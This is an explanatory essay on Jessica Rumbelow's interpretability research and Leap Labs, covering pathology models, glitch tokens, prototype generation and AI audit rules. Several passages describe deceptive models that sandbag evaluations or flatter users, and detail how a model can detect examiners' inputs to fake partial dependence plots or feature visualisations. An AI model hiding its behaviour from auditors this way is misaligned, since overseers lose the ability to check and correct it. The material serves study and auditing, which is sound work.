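# Jessica Rumbelow on what interpretability is for: debugging, trust and discovery

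## Who Rumbelow is and her first argument for interpretability, 2019 to 2022

Jessica Rumbelow is a machine learning researcher and the chief executive of Leap Laboratories (Leap Labs), an AI company she founded with Jugal Patel in 2023. She works on interpretability, which tries to explain in human terms what a trained model has learned and why it produces its outputs. Engineers build a neural network by choosing a structure and a collection of examples, and a training procedure then adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs are mostly right. Because engineers do not write the rules the network follows, it may work well without anyone knowing how. In 2022, Rumbelow argued for interpretability because of the danger from future AI. Later she wrote and spoke more about using it to find faults in models before people rely on them, and to get new scientific knowledge out of them.

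Before the company, she was a research scientist at the University of St Andrews, where she applied deep learning to digital pathology, the computer analysis of scanned tissue slides, and worked on a PhD. The university's repository lists her thesis, *Model agnostic interpretability* (2024), under the name Rumbelow, while its research portal lists it under Jessica Cooper, the name on her earlier papers. In 2022 she joined MATS, a programme in which newcomers to AI safety do research under established mentors. According to MATS's profile *Jessica Rumbelow*, Vice News covered the work she did there with fellow scholar Matthew Watkins on "glitch tokens", odd strings of text that make language models malfunction.

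### The pathology question

According to Leap Labs, Rumbelow was building AI systems for pathology in 2019 when she began to wonder what they had learned from their training data. Existing interpretability methods disappointed her, so she began developing her own, and found that "sometimes, her models knew things that she didn't". In *Scientific Discovery in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she raises the question about a network that diagnoses cancer, perhaps more accurately than people do: is it doing much the same thing as a pathologist, only more consistently, "or does it know something that we don't know?"

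She seems to have in mind a case involving immune cells. According to Summify's *Automating Scientific Discovery*, a machine-made summary of a later interview with her, the turning point was a model that identified immune cells in a way that pathologists could neither understand nor replicate. Two of her papers describe work of this kind and make the story more exact.

Patients with cancers of the same stage fare very differently, and this seems to depend partly on which immune cells have entered the tumour, and where. To distinguish cell types, laboratories use fluorescent antibodies that stick to proteins on the cell's surface. One such protocol takes nine hours and more than $70 in reagents per slide. The dye Hoechst costs pennies and takes ten minutes, but it binds to DNA, so it shows the nucleus and none of the surface proteins. Nobody had thought it possible to distinguish these cells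 using only the DNA stain. Cooper, Um and colleagues (2021), in *Hoechst Is All You Need*, asked "can a deep neural network learn to do something that human experts cannot?"

They imaged six lung cancer slides both ways, used the fluorescent images to label the cells, and trained a network to reproduce the labels from the Hoechst images alone. On the test images, an average of 91% of the pixels the network assigned to a cell type were correct (precision), and it found an average of 91% of the pixels that belonged to that type (recall). The sample was small, and the team had chosen the slides for their many immune cells. The image patches also overlapped by half, so test patches may have shared tissue with training patches, although the team saw no drop in performance when it held out one whole slide.

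The later, peer-reviewed version, *Lymphocyte Classification from Hoechst Stained Slides with Deep Learning* (2022), is more modest and more convincing. Cooper, Um and colleagues used thirty slides from thirty patients and looked for only one protein, CD3, which marks T cells. They trained the network on lung and colon cancers and tested it on kidney cancers, which were not in the training data. Accuracy was about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

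To find out what the network had picked up, the 2022 team first tried simpler models on measurements such as the area and roundness of each nucleus, and these did no better than chance. Then they retrained the network on images at half the magnification, which keeps a cell's shape but blurs its fine detail, and performance fell sharply. Finally, they made saliency maps, which score each part of an input by how much it influenced the output. The highest scores clustered inside the nucleus, and the cell's outer edge had little influence. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the texture of the chromatin, the packed DNA and protein in the nucleus, predicts whether a cell carries CD3.

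This only partly answers Rumbelow's question, because the maps would show a pathologist where to look but not what to look for. Retellings have also exaggerated the result. Live Forever Club's short biography, *Jessica Rumbelow*, describes her networks as outperforming human pathologists, but neither paper on the immune cells includes such a comparison. The papers do support the claim that the DNA stain holds information about cell type that experts had not known how to use. The 2021 preprint also concluded more generally that neural networks can be used for discovery as well as automation. This idea, which Leap Labs now sells, was therefore in print more than a year before Rumbelow's 2022 argument about dangerous AI.

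### Black boxes and how to probe them

Some models need no special methods. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, give the example of a formula that predicts a patient's risk of death *m* from age, immune cell count and cancer stage:

$$m = x_0\theta_0 + x_1\theta_1 + x_2\theta_2$$

Each $x$ is a measurement and each $\theta$ is a weight that the model has learned. Anyone can read off how much a year of age adds. But a formula like this cannot capture cases where, say, age matters only at certain stages of the disease. A neural network can, because it passes the measurements through several layers of weights with a non-linear function $a$ between them. With three layers the prediction becomes

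$$m = W_3\,a(W_2\,a(W_1x + b_1) + b_2) + b_3$$

and no single number in the weights $W$ or the offsets $b$ now stands for the effect of age. People call such a model a black box: they can print out every number in it and be none the wiser.

Methods for explaining a model are either model-specific or model-agnostic. A model-specific method needs access to the model's internal state or assumes a particular architecture (the layout of its parts). Many saliency methods for image networks are of this kind and use gradients, which measure how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. A model-agnostic method, in Rumbelow's usage, only changes the input and observes the output. The model could be a neural network or, in her own examples, a set of water-filled pipes or a person following instructions.

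The basic model-agnostic technique is perturbation. Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph of a dog on a lead a "dog" score of 0.90. Cover one region at a time with plain grey, run the classifier again, and write down how far the score falls. The numbers here are invented:

| Region covered | "Dog" score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
| Grass in one corner | 0.89 | 0.01 |
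| The lead | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| The dog's head | 0.35 | 0.55 |

A saliency map shows each fall as brightness in the corresponding region. This one would show that the classifier relies mainly on the dog's head, which is reassuring, but also to some extent on the lead, which isn't reassuring because a lead is not part of a dog.

The procedure has its own weaknesses. If the photograph held two dogs, covering either one might barely lower the score, because the other would keep it high, and the map would rate both as unimportant. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own method, which also disturbs one area at a time. The result can also depend on what fills the covered region (grey, a blur, the local average), and they call the best choice an open question. Perturbation is also slow. RISE, an earlier method that they tested, runs the network on thousands of randomly masked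 copies of each picture and took over 23 seconds per image, compared with a tenth of a second or less for methods that use the network's internals. Rumbelow's doctoral work included a faster version, hierarchical perturbation, that took about a second.

### The argument of November 2022

While at MATS, Rumbelow published a short post on why model-agnostic interpretability deserved more attention. She assumed her readers already thought interpretability worthwhile. The advantage of model-agnostic methods that interested her most was that they should carry over to future systems.

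Her argument starts from a worry about artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Safety researchers were working hard to understand the models of the time, especially GPT-type language models. But the system that turns out to be dangerous might have a different architecture to which their methods don't transfer, and much of what they had learned could then be irrelevant just when people needed it.

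She wrote that the seriousness of the worry depends on two things. The first is how hard it would be to adapt a model-specific method to a new architecture. Her intuition was that this is probably not trivial, even if the new system, like current ones, were a feed-forward neural network trained by gradient descent, and she planned to spend research time finding out. The second is how likely such a change of architecture is, and how much time would then remain to develop new methods before the new systems became dangerous. She was quite uncertain about this and expected opinions to differ widely, mostly in line with how soon people expected dangerous AI to arrive. But she thought the stakes were so high that even a possible shift made the work important.

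If adaptation is hard and a shift at least somewhat likely, some effort should go to methods that don't assume any particular architecture. She called the case moderately strong and added that nobody else seemed to be doing the work. Her argument was based entirely on AI risk. She mentioned no customer or product, and no model then in use that needed fixing.

Most of the replies were friendly, but several raised substantive points. One reader had heard that saliency maps, the best-known model-agnostic tool, had a poor record. The complaint goes back to a 2018 paper by Julius Adebayo and others, who tested saliency methods with what they called sanity checks. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when someone scrambles the network's weights. With some methods the map hardly changed, and it was about as informative as the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines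 without using the network at all. Rumbelow answered that this was true only of some gradient-based methods, which are model-specific, and that perturbation does not have the same kind of problem.

She was right about the target of the criticism, and perturbation should fare better because its scores are differences in the model's actual output, so a scrambled model will generally give a different map. Her direct evidence was thinner, more an illustration than a test. Cooper and colleagues had trained a small network to read handwritten digits and made maps for one example of each digit, and the maps differed sensibly from digit to digit. Passing a sanity check is also a low bar, since a map can be faithful to the model and still leave its user unsure what the model is doing, as the chromatin maps did.

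Another commenter objected to treating "model-agnostic" as a synonym for "black-box". They argued that a method can look inside a model and still work on many architectures, and they expected alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) to need exactly such methods. Someone else replied that a method that looks inside a model must rely on some particular structure, and to that extent is no longer agnostic. Another reply was that full generality makes a description less useful, since one can describe any AI system as a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, but learn almost nothing useful about the system by doing so.

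Rumbelow's own work gives the objector some support. In the 2021 preprint, Cooper and colleagues used feature visualisation, which generates an input that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. The procedure used gradients, so it was not model-agnostic by the definition in her post, but it would run on almost any network trained by gradient descent. A method can therefore make some assumptions about a network without being tied to one architecture, and her argument gives no reason to skip such methods.

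The objection that seems hardest to answer came from a reader who imagined a dolphin classifier that relies on the blue background when the animal is in the sea and on the animal's shape everywhere else. Saliency maps explain one image at a time, so someone who made them only for photographs taken at sea would never learn of the second rule. A researcher who had found the circuit responsible, meaning the group of connected units that carries out the computation, could in principle work out every condition that activates it. A black-box tester could also find the second rule by trying a dolphin on a beach, but would first have to think of trying it. Missing a rule is a nuisance in a photo classifier, but it is nearly the whole difficulty with the systems Rumbelow was worried about, because the behaviour that matters most may appear only in situations that nobody thought to test.

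One commenter suggested that if models of the current type might become dangerous soon, it makes sense to deal with them first and use the time gained to prepare for the next type. The same commenter thought there were good reasons to work on model-agnostic methods whether or not the danger came from a new architecture. Rumbelow claimed only that some resources should go to such methods, and these objections don't defeat that claim. They do weaken the case for model-agnostic methods as the answer to her worry about new architectures. A method that transfers to every future system because it requires so little of them may also reveal too little about the one that turns out to be dangerous.

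### Guardian AI

In another post that month, Rumbelow argued that misaligned AI systems are already all around us, by which she meant the recommendation algorithms behind TikTok, Twitter and YouTube. These pursue attention or money with little regard for a user's longer-term good, and she had deleted TikTok herself. She proposed a "guardian AI", a wrapper around an existing service that would change what the service optimises for. It might make a Twitter feed more informative and less likely to draw its reader into pointless arguments, or steer YouTube towards mathematics lectures rather than popular science. She also saw it as a low-stakes way to practise on the serious research problem of giving a machine a workable stand-in for human flourishing without constant human input.

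A commenter who had built something similar for YouTube warned that such tools need many users before they work well. Another expected people to abuse shared labels by flagging their opponents' posts as clickbait. When someone asked whether developers could build it right away, Rumbelow said she thought so, and that she was considering pursuing it after MATS but would need a couple of cofounders. A few months later she instead started Leap Labs, which returned to her research subject and announced that it was building a "universal interpretability engine", designed with a "model-agnostic mindset".

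## The 2023 case for an interpretability company: safety, audits and trust

Leap Labs announced itself in March 2023 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people worried about AI risk discuss research. Its planned engine would take in a trained model, ideally with its training data, and explain what the model had learned in terms a person could follow. Leap Labs required its methods to give the same explanation whatever random numbers they started from. Every adjustable setting had to have a theoretical reason behind it, because a researcher who adjusts settings until the result looks sensible may end up with an explanation that reflects their own expectations. The methods also had to assume little about a model's architecture, a principle Rumbelow had argued for in 2022.

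### Five aims

The first of the announcement's five aims was to grow interpretability and AI safety "in the real world". As a for-profit company, Leap Labs planned to expand quickly and to hire and train researchers and engineers. It thought the field needed meaningful jobs nearly as much as it needed people to fill them. The customers' main role in this aim is to pay for the salaries. The benefit to safety depends on what the new staff work on, and a company's customers partly decide that.

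Leap Labs also wanted to slow down "potentially dangerous broad domain systems", meaning general-purpose models such as chatbots. It planned to red-team these models, attacking them in public to show how fragile they were, and to use the results to argue for caution. Interpretability would make the failures easier to find. Press coverage of the glitch tokens had recently shown that a strange enough failure attracts publicity, but the company gave no evidence that publicity slows developers down. A developer may just as well patch the fault and continue at the same pace. This aim serves only safety, and it is hard to see who would pay for it.

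By contrast, the company wanted to speed up the development of narrow systems, which learn from the data of one domain. As in the immune cell work, it hoped to learn something new from the models, this time using huge scientific datasets. It is easy to imagine customers for this. The benefit to safety is indirect, because progress would come from systems too limited to be dangerous. Leap Labs called this work "an important side quest".

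Leap Labs based its fourth aim on a forecast that governments and companies would start to regulate and audit powerful models more explicitly, at the very least to prevent bias. It wanted the rules to actually make models safer, and wanted audits to rest on "(our) state-of-the-art interpretability work". The bracketed "our" reflects the company's commercial interest. Better audits would serve the public, but a company has a conflict of interest if it helps decide what an audit must contain and also sells it.

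Finally, Leap Labs wanted interpretability to become a default part of AI development, with every leading AI lab using a safety-focused system. This would serve both customers and safety, since a lab that finds its model's faults early has a better product. But this aim is in tension with the second, because Leap Labs hoped to sign up the same labs it meant to embarrass in public.

### Grants and a paid engine

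On 14 April 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for work on risks to humanity's future, awarded Rumbelow $195,000 to start the organisation. According to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which the same grantmakers run, the plan was to automate interpretability for many kinds of model and sustain the long-term research through commercial uses. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, recommended another $230,000 for research on interpretability, "particularly model agnostic interpretability". Open Philanthropy relied mainly on an outside technical adviser and counted the grant as work on the risks from advanced AI.

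The company's business model was not settled, but Rumbelow said it would probably sell access to the engine through an API, which would let customers' software use it remotely. Selected researchers might get free or cheaper access. Alternatively, the company could publish the code and charge for a hosted version with technical support.

One commenter gave what may be the best reason for starting an interpretability company. They argued that if interpretability is to help at all with artificial general intelligence (AGI), people need to have used and stress-tested it in working products long before AGI arrives. Paying customers complain when a tool fails, while a research group can go years without hearing from anyone who depends on its results.

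Customers can also pull a company away from its purpose. Another reader asked whether Leap Labs had considered becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Leap Labs replied, "We're looking into it!" The worry was reasonable, since MATS now describes the company as funded by venture capital and developing interpretability for knowledge discovery, which was once its side quest. Investors were willing to fund the other path too. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* reports that the interpretability company raised $50 million within a year of its founding, with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, among the investors.

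### Could it make AI more dangerous?

Understanding a model helps people improve it as well as check it. A commenter on the announcement thought Leap Labs' approach could easily justify research that looks like safety work but in practice makes AI more capable. They asked what the company was doing to avoid this.

Rumbelow accepted that the risk existed but thought the benefit to safety outweighed it, because any gains would mostly be specific to one model. For example, if the engine found that a model trained on a certain dataset was biased in some domain, its developers could retrain it with more varied data from that domain, but they wouldn't learn how to improve every model of its kind. She named no safeguard, but said she was thinking about the problem a lot and would welcome more input.

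Stephen Casper, a computer scientist now at the Harvard Kennedy School, liked the aims concerning real-world work and regulation but objected to the aim of speeding up narrow systems. He wrote that basic insights into AI serve capabilities as well as safety, so the effects could be very good or very bad. He thought the aim might be "safety washing", or passing off ordinary AI work as safety work, though he said the same of much alignment research, including some of his own. He also knew of almost no cases where interpretability had produced useful knowledge about the world.

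Rumbelow replied that his worry would be fair if the company were building state-of-the-art broad systems to learn from them, but it wanted to use narrow ones. She gave three examples of discoveries and asked whether such narrow systems worried him. He answered that they did not, but that methods that work on them might. He then said that the work seemed quite possibly useful, and that he had been confused because he had assumed this aim was about existential safety.

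Her point about narrow systems is a good defence of the discovery work, because a network that classifies cells on tissue slides won't deceive its owners or seek power. But it doesn't defend the rest of the plan, in which the engine would run inside every leading AI lab. It also doesn't answer Casper's doubt about methods, because the engine was supposed to be universal. A method that explains a pathology model while assuming little about its architecture may well work on a chatbot too.

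The claim that gains would be specific to one model is weaker. Each repair may work in only one model, but a tool that finds such repairs in any model is a general way to improve models. Rumbelow and Casper were among the roughly thirty researchers who wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. The review lists better training and faster operation among the field's goals. It suggests that a developer who understands a model could skip unnecessary steps in its computation, choose better training data and devise cheaper ways to train. Developers could reuse such techniques from one model to the next.

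The review gathers its authors' perspectives, so each author may not endorse every claim. It also concerns methods that look inside a network, which are more useful for redesigning the network than explanations based on its inputs and outputs. Leap Labs' methods are black-box, and this therefore supports Rumbelow's conclusion better than the reason she gave. As for safety washing, the company was candid in calling science a side quest, but it was also asking for money from people who give to reduce AI risk.

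### Finding faults and catching deception

Many alignment researchers want to use interpretability for the harder job of catching a model that hides what it is doing. The best-known version of this case is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He fears that training could unintentionally produce systems that deceive people or seek power. Talking to such a system is a poor way to find out. He compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, since the answer may tell you something but you can't rely on it.

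He hopes instead for a "brain scan" that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie and weaknesses that let users get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic has rehearsed this by having one team plant a fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and asking other teams to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

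Rumbelow's aims overlap considerably with this programme. Amodei also expects interpretability to help banks and other cautious users set limits on a model's possible errors, and to show biologists what a model has learned from DNA and protein data. He says Anthropic will try to sell it to industries that need explanations for decisions. Sharkey and colleagues name extracting knowledge as one of the field's goals, citing the immune cell work as one example, and list debugging alongside the search for unsafe reasoning. They also concede that interpretability had so far produced few tools that make leading AI systems safer "in the real world", a gap that Leap Labs had set out to fill and had described in the same words.

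The two programmes differ in the problems they are trying to detect. Changing a model's inputs and watching its outputs is a fair way to look for an ordinary bias, because the model is not hiding it. But a deceptive model would use its outputs to deceive. Sharkey and colleagues warn that such tests may miss a model that deliberately does badly on an evaluation or gives answers to suit the user's beliefs. Rumbelow's preference for methods that treat the model as a black box is therefore a serious handicap in detecting deception.

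They also need different amounts of evidence. A customer gains from every fault a tool finds, even if the tool misses others. Someone deciding whether to release a very powerful model wants to know that nothing dangerous remains, and Sharkey and colleagues think a strong claim of that kind would require substantial progress. They share Rumbelow's concern that future systems may have new architectures, and note that most mechanistic research has covered only three model families. But they also report that some methods have already transferred between architectures, which makes her concern less pressing than it seemed in 2022.

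### What the law asks for

Rumbelow was right that regulation and audits were coming. It is less clear that they need what she hoped to sell.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest. Article 86 covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that score people for credit, and that seriously affect someone. That person can require the organisation that used the system to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A bank might explain that a scoring model had rated the applicant as a poor risk, that income and existing debts counted most, and that an employee had confirmed the refusal. If the model is complex, the bank may need an attribution method to learn which factors counted most. Article 13 adds that a high-risk system must be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output. Neither article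 prescribes a method.

For the most powerful general-purpose models, the Act requires evaluations and reports of serious incidents. Sharkey and colleagues argue that interpretability could help with both, for instance by revealing whether a model is underperforming on purpose. Developers can also run evaluations without interpretability.

American rules focus on the auditor. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. In *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), The Paypers likened the Illinois law to California's, under which developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents. An auditor can check whether a company follows its published framework without explaining any of its models' outputs.

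The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the content of the audits has not been settled. The phrase "internal controls" suggests management procedures more than neural networks.

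Of these measures, only the European Act gives people a right to an explanation. The American ones reportedly require documents, procedures and outside checks. One reason may be that lawmakers would not know what to ask for. Amodei, a strong advocate of interpretability, thought in 2025 that it was too early to make it compulsory, and wanted companies to disclose how they use it. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue that audits, certification and insurance all need causal evidence from inside the model. But Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (2026), still presents such auditing as a research agenda, not a finished system.

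Rumbelow's forecast has done best in insurance, where regulators do ask for interpretability. State regulators in the United States review the models insurers use to set prices, and their national association has published guidelines for these reviews. In *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) explain that an insurer using certain complex models should supply plots of how each factor relates to the predictions, and a rational explanation of what the plots show. They also show how to fake such interpretations.

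### Plots that hide what a model does

Their target is the partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average prediction varies with one factor, such as a driver's age. To find the value for age 20, an analyst takes every customer's record, changes the age to 20, leaves everything else alone, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for each age gives a curve. In symbols, for a factor $j$ and $n$ customers,

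$$PD_j(x_j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(x_j,\, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big)$$

where $f$ is the model and $x_{-j}^{(i)}$ is everything in customer $i$'s record except factor $j$. The method is model-agnostic, and its weakness is that it invents people. A customer of 55 with thirty years' driving experience becomes a 20-year-old with thirty years' driving experience, and the model's prediction for this impossible driver counts as much as any other.

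A dishonest insurer can exploit this by replacing its model $f$ with

$$a(x) = (1 - c(x))\,f(x) + c(x)\,g(x)$$

Here $c$ is a detector that gives 0 for a realistic record and 1 for an unrealistic one. Xin and colleagues build it by training a classifier to tell real records from fake ones, whose values they draw at random without regard to which combinations occur in life. Realistic customers get the original prediction $f$, and unrealistic ones get $g$, which the insurer chooses to produce the curve it wants.

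Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model gives realistic 20-year-olds a 30% chance of making a claim, and that the insurer wants the plot to show 15% at every age. If 60% of the altered records are impossible, it sets $g$ to 5% for those:

$$0.4 \times 0.30 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.15$$

With similar adjustments at other ages the plot becomes a flat line, and age seems not to matter. A real 20-year-old still gets 30%.

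The team tried this on car insurance claims and on data from COMPAS, a system that American courts have used to predict reoffending. In both cases the attack could hide a model's discriminatory behaviour while keeping almost all of the original predictions, and one altered model could produce several false plots at once. Giving the auditor the dataset would not reveal the attack, because it does not change the data. The team published the finding in an insurance journal in 2025. Huang and Hooker, writing for business readers, call the result "interpretability arbitrage", meaning that the explanation satisfies the regulator while the decisions stay the same.

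The plots can also mislead by accident. If a factor raises the prediction for one group and lowers it for another, the two effects may cancel and leave a flat line. Leap Labs' rules about reproducible methods and principled settings would not have helped against a rigged model, which produces the same false plot every time. Other model-agnostic methods are vulnerable in the same way. Xin and colleagues cite earlier attacks on LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that also alter inputs. A photograph with a grey square over the dog's head is as unnatural as the experienced 20-year-old, so a rigged model could detect it too. An auditor who can read the code might notice the detector, but researchers have also fooled methods that use a network's internals.

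Huang and Hooker advise companies to treat explanations as signals and to check how the model affects real groups of customers, such as those of a particular age or location. This is sensible for a bias audit, and it doesn't require interpretability.

The rigged insurance model is also a small, deliberately built example of what Amodei fears. It detects the inputs an examiner would use and behaves well on those. An explanation is therefore most useful to people who want to find the fault, such as a team debugging its own model, and weakest as evidence from a company that wants to pass an audit. Barez proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice when the model is wrong, a test that suits both situations. By that standard, even a clear explanation fails if it makes people trust a wrong answer.

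## Finding failures and biases before deployment, 2023 to 2024

Teams normally start looking for faults in their own models by running them on a test set, a collection of examples kept out of training, and counting the mistakes. This finds only the kinds of mistake that those examples provoke. If every goldfish in the test set is swimming in a tank, a classifier that has only learned to recognise water can score as well as one that has learned to recognise goldfish.

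Rumbelow claims that an explanation of what the model has learned can expose such a fault without an example of it. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) illustrated this with a goldfish detector. Feature visualisation can generate the input that maximises the "goldfish" score. If that picture showed water but no fish, the developers would know to collect more training data. But they would have to be sure that the picture accurately showed what the model had learned, and Rumbelow had explained in 2022 why that is hard.

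### The missing answer key

In a short post from her time at MATS, Rumbelow placed descriptions of a model on a line running from precise to interpretable. At one end is the full list of a network's weights, which nobody can read, and at the other is a description like "This model classifies cats", which conveys almost nothing. A useful explanation lies somewhere in between. If one method indicates that a cat classifier relies on ears and whiskers, and another indicates eyes and tails, both explanations are easy to understand, but nobody has a correct answer to compare them with. Sanity checks can eliminate a plainly broken method, but they can't settle a disagreement between two methods that pass.

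Researchers often judge an explanation by whether it looks sensible, which Rumbelow thought "a terrible idea". If a model relies on something odd, the accurate explanation will look wrong. She had met this problem in her own paper on hierarchical perturbation (Cooper and colleagues), where she and her colleagues scored their saliency maps partly on the "pointing game", a standard benchmark that gives a map a point if its brightest spot falls on the object being classified. A classifier might recognise a fridge partly by the microwave next to it, and a map that accurately highlighted the microwave would not get the point. They called the benchmark flawed, but used it because it was the usual comparison.

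She suggested testing interpretability methods on models so simple that researchers already know the right answer. Saliency maps, for example, can be tested on addition. If the "model" adds the inputs 5, 0 and 2 to get 7, the inputs contribute exactly 5, 0 and 2, and any other map is wrong. A commenter pointed out that nobody knows how well success on toy models carries over to real ones, which are more complex and perhaps complex in different ways. Researchers can also plant a fault in a realistic network and see whether a method finds it, as a later contest did.

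### Glitch tokens

Rumbelow is best known for a model failure that she and Watkins found by accident. Early in 2023 they were adapting feature visualisation to language models, searching for prompts that make a chosen output as likely as possible. These models read text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and represent each token as a point in a space where related tokens tend to lie close together. When Rumbelow and Watkins sorted the points into clusters, they kept finding the same few strange strings near the centres, including "SolidGoldMagikarp". They asked ChatGPT to repeat that string, and it answered "distribute". They then ran a similar test on a version of GPT-3 with all 50,257 tokens, used ChatGPT to narrow down the candidates, and identified 374 problem tokens, about 133 of them "truly weird". GPT-3 responded to some with evasions and to others with insults. Rumbelow and Watkins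 suggested that the token list came from scraped web text, including game logs and the back ends of shopping sites, and that the developers may have left much of this text out of the training data, so the tokens would hardly ever have appeared in training. An ordinary test set would probably not have contained them either, so the episode supports the claim that interpretability research finds failures that testing misses. It supports the debugging claim less strongly, because no explanation of what the model had learned predicted the fault. Within nine days of the post about the tokens, OpenAI had apparently patched ChatGPT, and *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) later presented ways to detect such tokens automatically.

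### Prototype Generation

Later in 2023 Leap Labs published a debugging method for image classifiers. In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) define a prototype as an input that activates one class as strongly as possible while keeping the network's internal activity close to what natural pictures produce. Without the second condition, the resulting picture may score very highly but look like noise.

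The procedure starts from random pixels and adjusts them until the classifier rates every class about equally likely, so that the starting picture favours none of them. Over 512 small steps it then changes the pixels to raise the score of the chosen class. A penalty on large differences between neighbouring pixels suppresses high-frequency noise, the fine speckle that can raise a score without showing anything recognisable. The procedure also resizes, rotates and shifts the picture at random as it goes, so a feature has to survive these changes to keep raising the score. In symbols, the prototype for class $c$ is roughly

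$$P_c = \arg\min_x \; \mathbb{E}_T\big[-h_c(T(x))\big] + \lambda\, L_{hf}(x)$$

where $h_c$ is the classifier's score for the class, $T$ is a random transformation, $L_{hf}$ is the penalty on noise and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The paper calls the method model-agnostic, but like other feature visualisation it needs gradients, so it wouldn't work on a model that its owner keeps behind an API.

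To check that prototypes activate a network in much the same way as real photographs, the authors tested two standard classifiers on eleven random classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each class, they averaged the network's activity over 100 photographs and compared the prototype's activity with that average, layer by layer. They measured the match with Spearman similarity, which is 1 when the units in a layer have the same order of activation in both cases and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

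| Compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On average, the prototypes were slightly closer to the class average than real photographs were. The improvement over older feature visualisation looks much larger. For the three classes the paper illustrates, the prototypes scored between 0.53 and 0.61 on ResNet-18, while the older method's pictures scored between 0.22 and 0.33, lower than unrelated photographs typically do.

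Tagade and Rumbelow also set a stricter condition, that a prototype should be at least as close to the average as any natural photograph in every layer. In ResNet-18, this held in only 38 of 67 layers. Being closer to the average than single photographs may also be easier than it sounds, because an average smooths out the quirks of individual pictures and a prototype has no particular background or camera angle to move it away from that average. Tagade and Rumbelow had chosen their random transformations by trying 125 combinations on the goldfish class and keeping the one with the highest Spearman similarity. Goldfish was not among the eleven test classes, but the high scores partly reflect this selection. Choosing settings by score is better than picking the prettiest image, but it doesn't meet Leap Labs' own rule that every setting should have a theoretical reason.

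### The academic gown

The paper's main example of debugging concerns the class "academic gown". ResNet-18's prototype for it included a prominent light-skinned face, so the authors predicted that the classifier would do worse on gowns worn by darker-skinned people. They collected 50 photographs of lighter-skinned people in gowns and 50 of darker-skinned people from the internet, keeping image quality, setting and size roughly equal. The classifier recognised the gown in 72.5% of the pictures of lighter-skinned people and 60% of those of darker-skinned people. The authors then inspected the ImageNet training photographs and found that lighter-skinned people were over-represented. A developer could then add more varied pictures and retrain the model.

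This is how debugging with explanations should work, but the evidence is weak. With 50 photographs in each group, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in five if the classifier treated both groups alike. A score of 72.5% isn't possible on 50 photographs, so the actual count must have been different. Anyone worried about bias might also have thought to check skin colour without seeing a prototype.

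A second, less obvious prediction concerned the "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap. Its prototype showed much less of a face than the one for the gown, so the authors expected the classifier to mistake caps for gowns in pictures with faces. Accuracy on caps was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one, although none of the pictures with faces contained a gown. Leap Labs later offered prototypes in a software package, the Leap Labs Interpretability Engine, which customers could run on their own classifiers.

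### What a maximum can't guarantee

Tagade and Rumbelow were partly answering a critique from earlier that year. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a network with a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualisation shows a doughnut. A small added circuit detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic picture and switches the unit's behaviour, much as the rigged insurance model does. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The team wasn't suggesting that developers commonly do this. They then looked for a similar problem in an unaltered network, InceptionV1, by comparing the activity that different pictures caused. Through the first two-thirds of the network, generated pictures of a class were about as dissimilar to photographs of that class as photographs of unrelated classes were. *Prototype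 Generation* adapts this check in its Spearman comparison, and prototypes do much better on it.

Better pictures don't get round the rest of the critique, which is a proof. Feature visualisation looks for the input that gives a unit its highest activation, and sometimes also the one that gives its lowest. Suppose someone knows both inputs and both values exactly, and has to predict the activation $f(x)$ for a new picture $x$. They could ignore the visualisations and always guess the midpoint, which is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for neural networks no use of the visualisations can guarantee anything better. Whatever rule turns them into a prediction $\hat f$, there is some network $f'$ with the same highest and lowest points for which

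$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - \hat f(x)\big| \;\geq\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

If a goldfish score runs from 0 to 1, always guessing 0.5 is wrong by at most 0.5. Even knowing the most goldfish-like input exactly doesn't guarantee a smaller error, just as knowing the highest and lowest points in a country isn't enough to work out the altitude of a particular town. Guaranteeing a smaller error requires already knowing a great deal about the function, for example that it is a straight line in a single variable.

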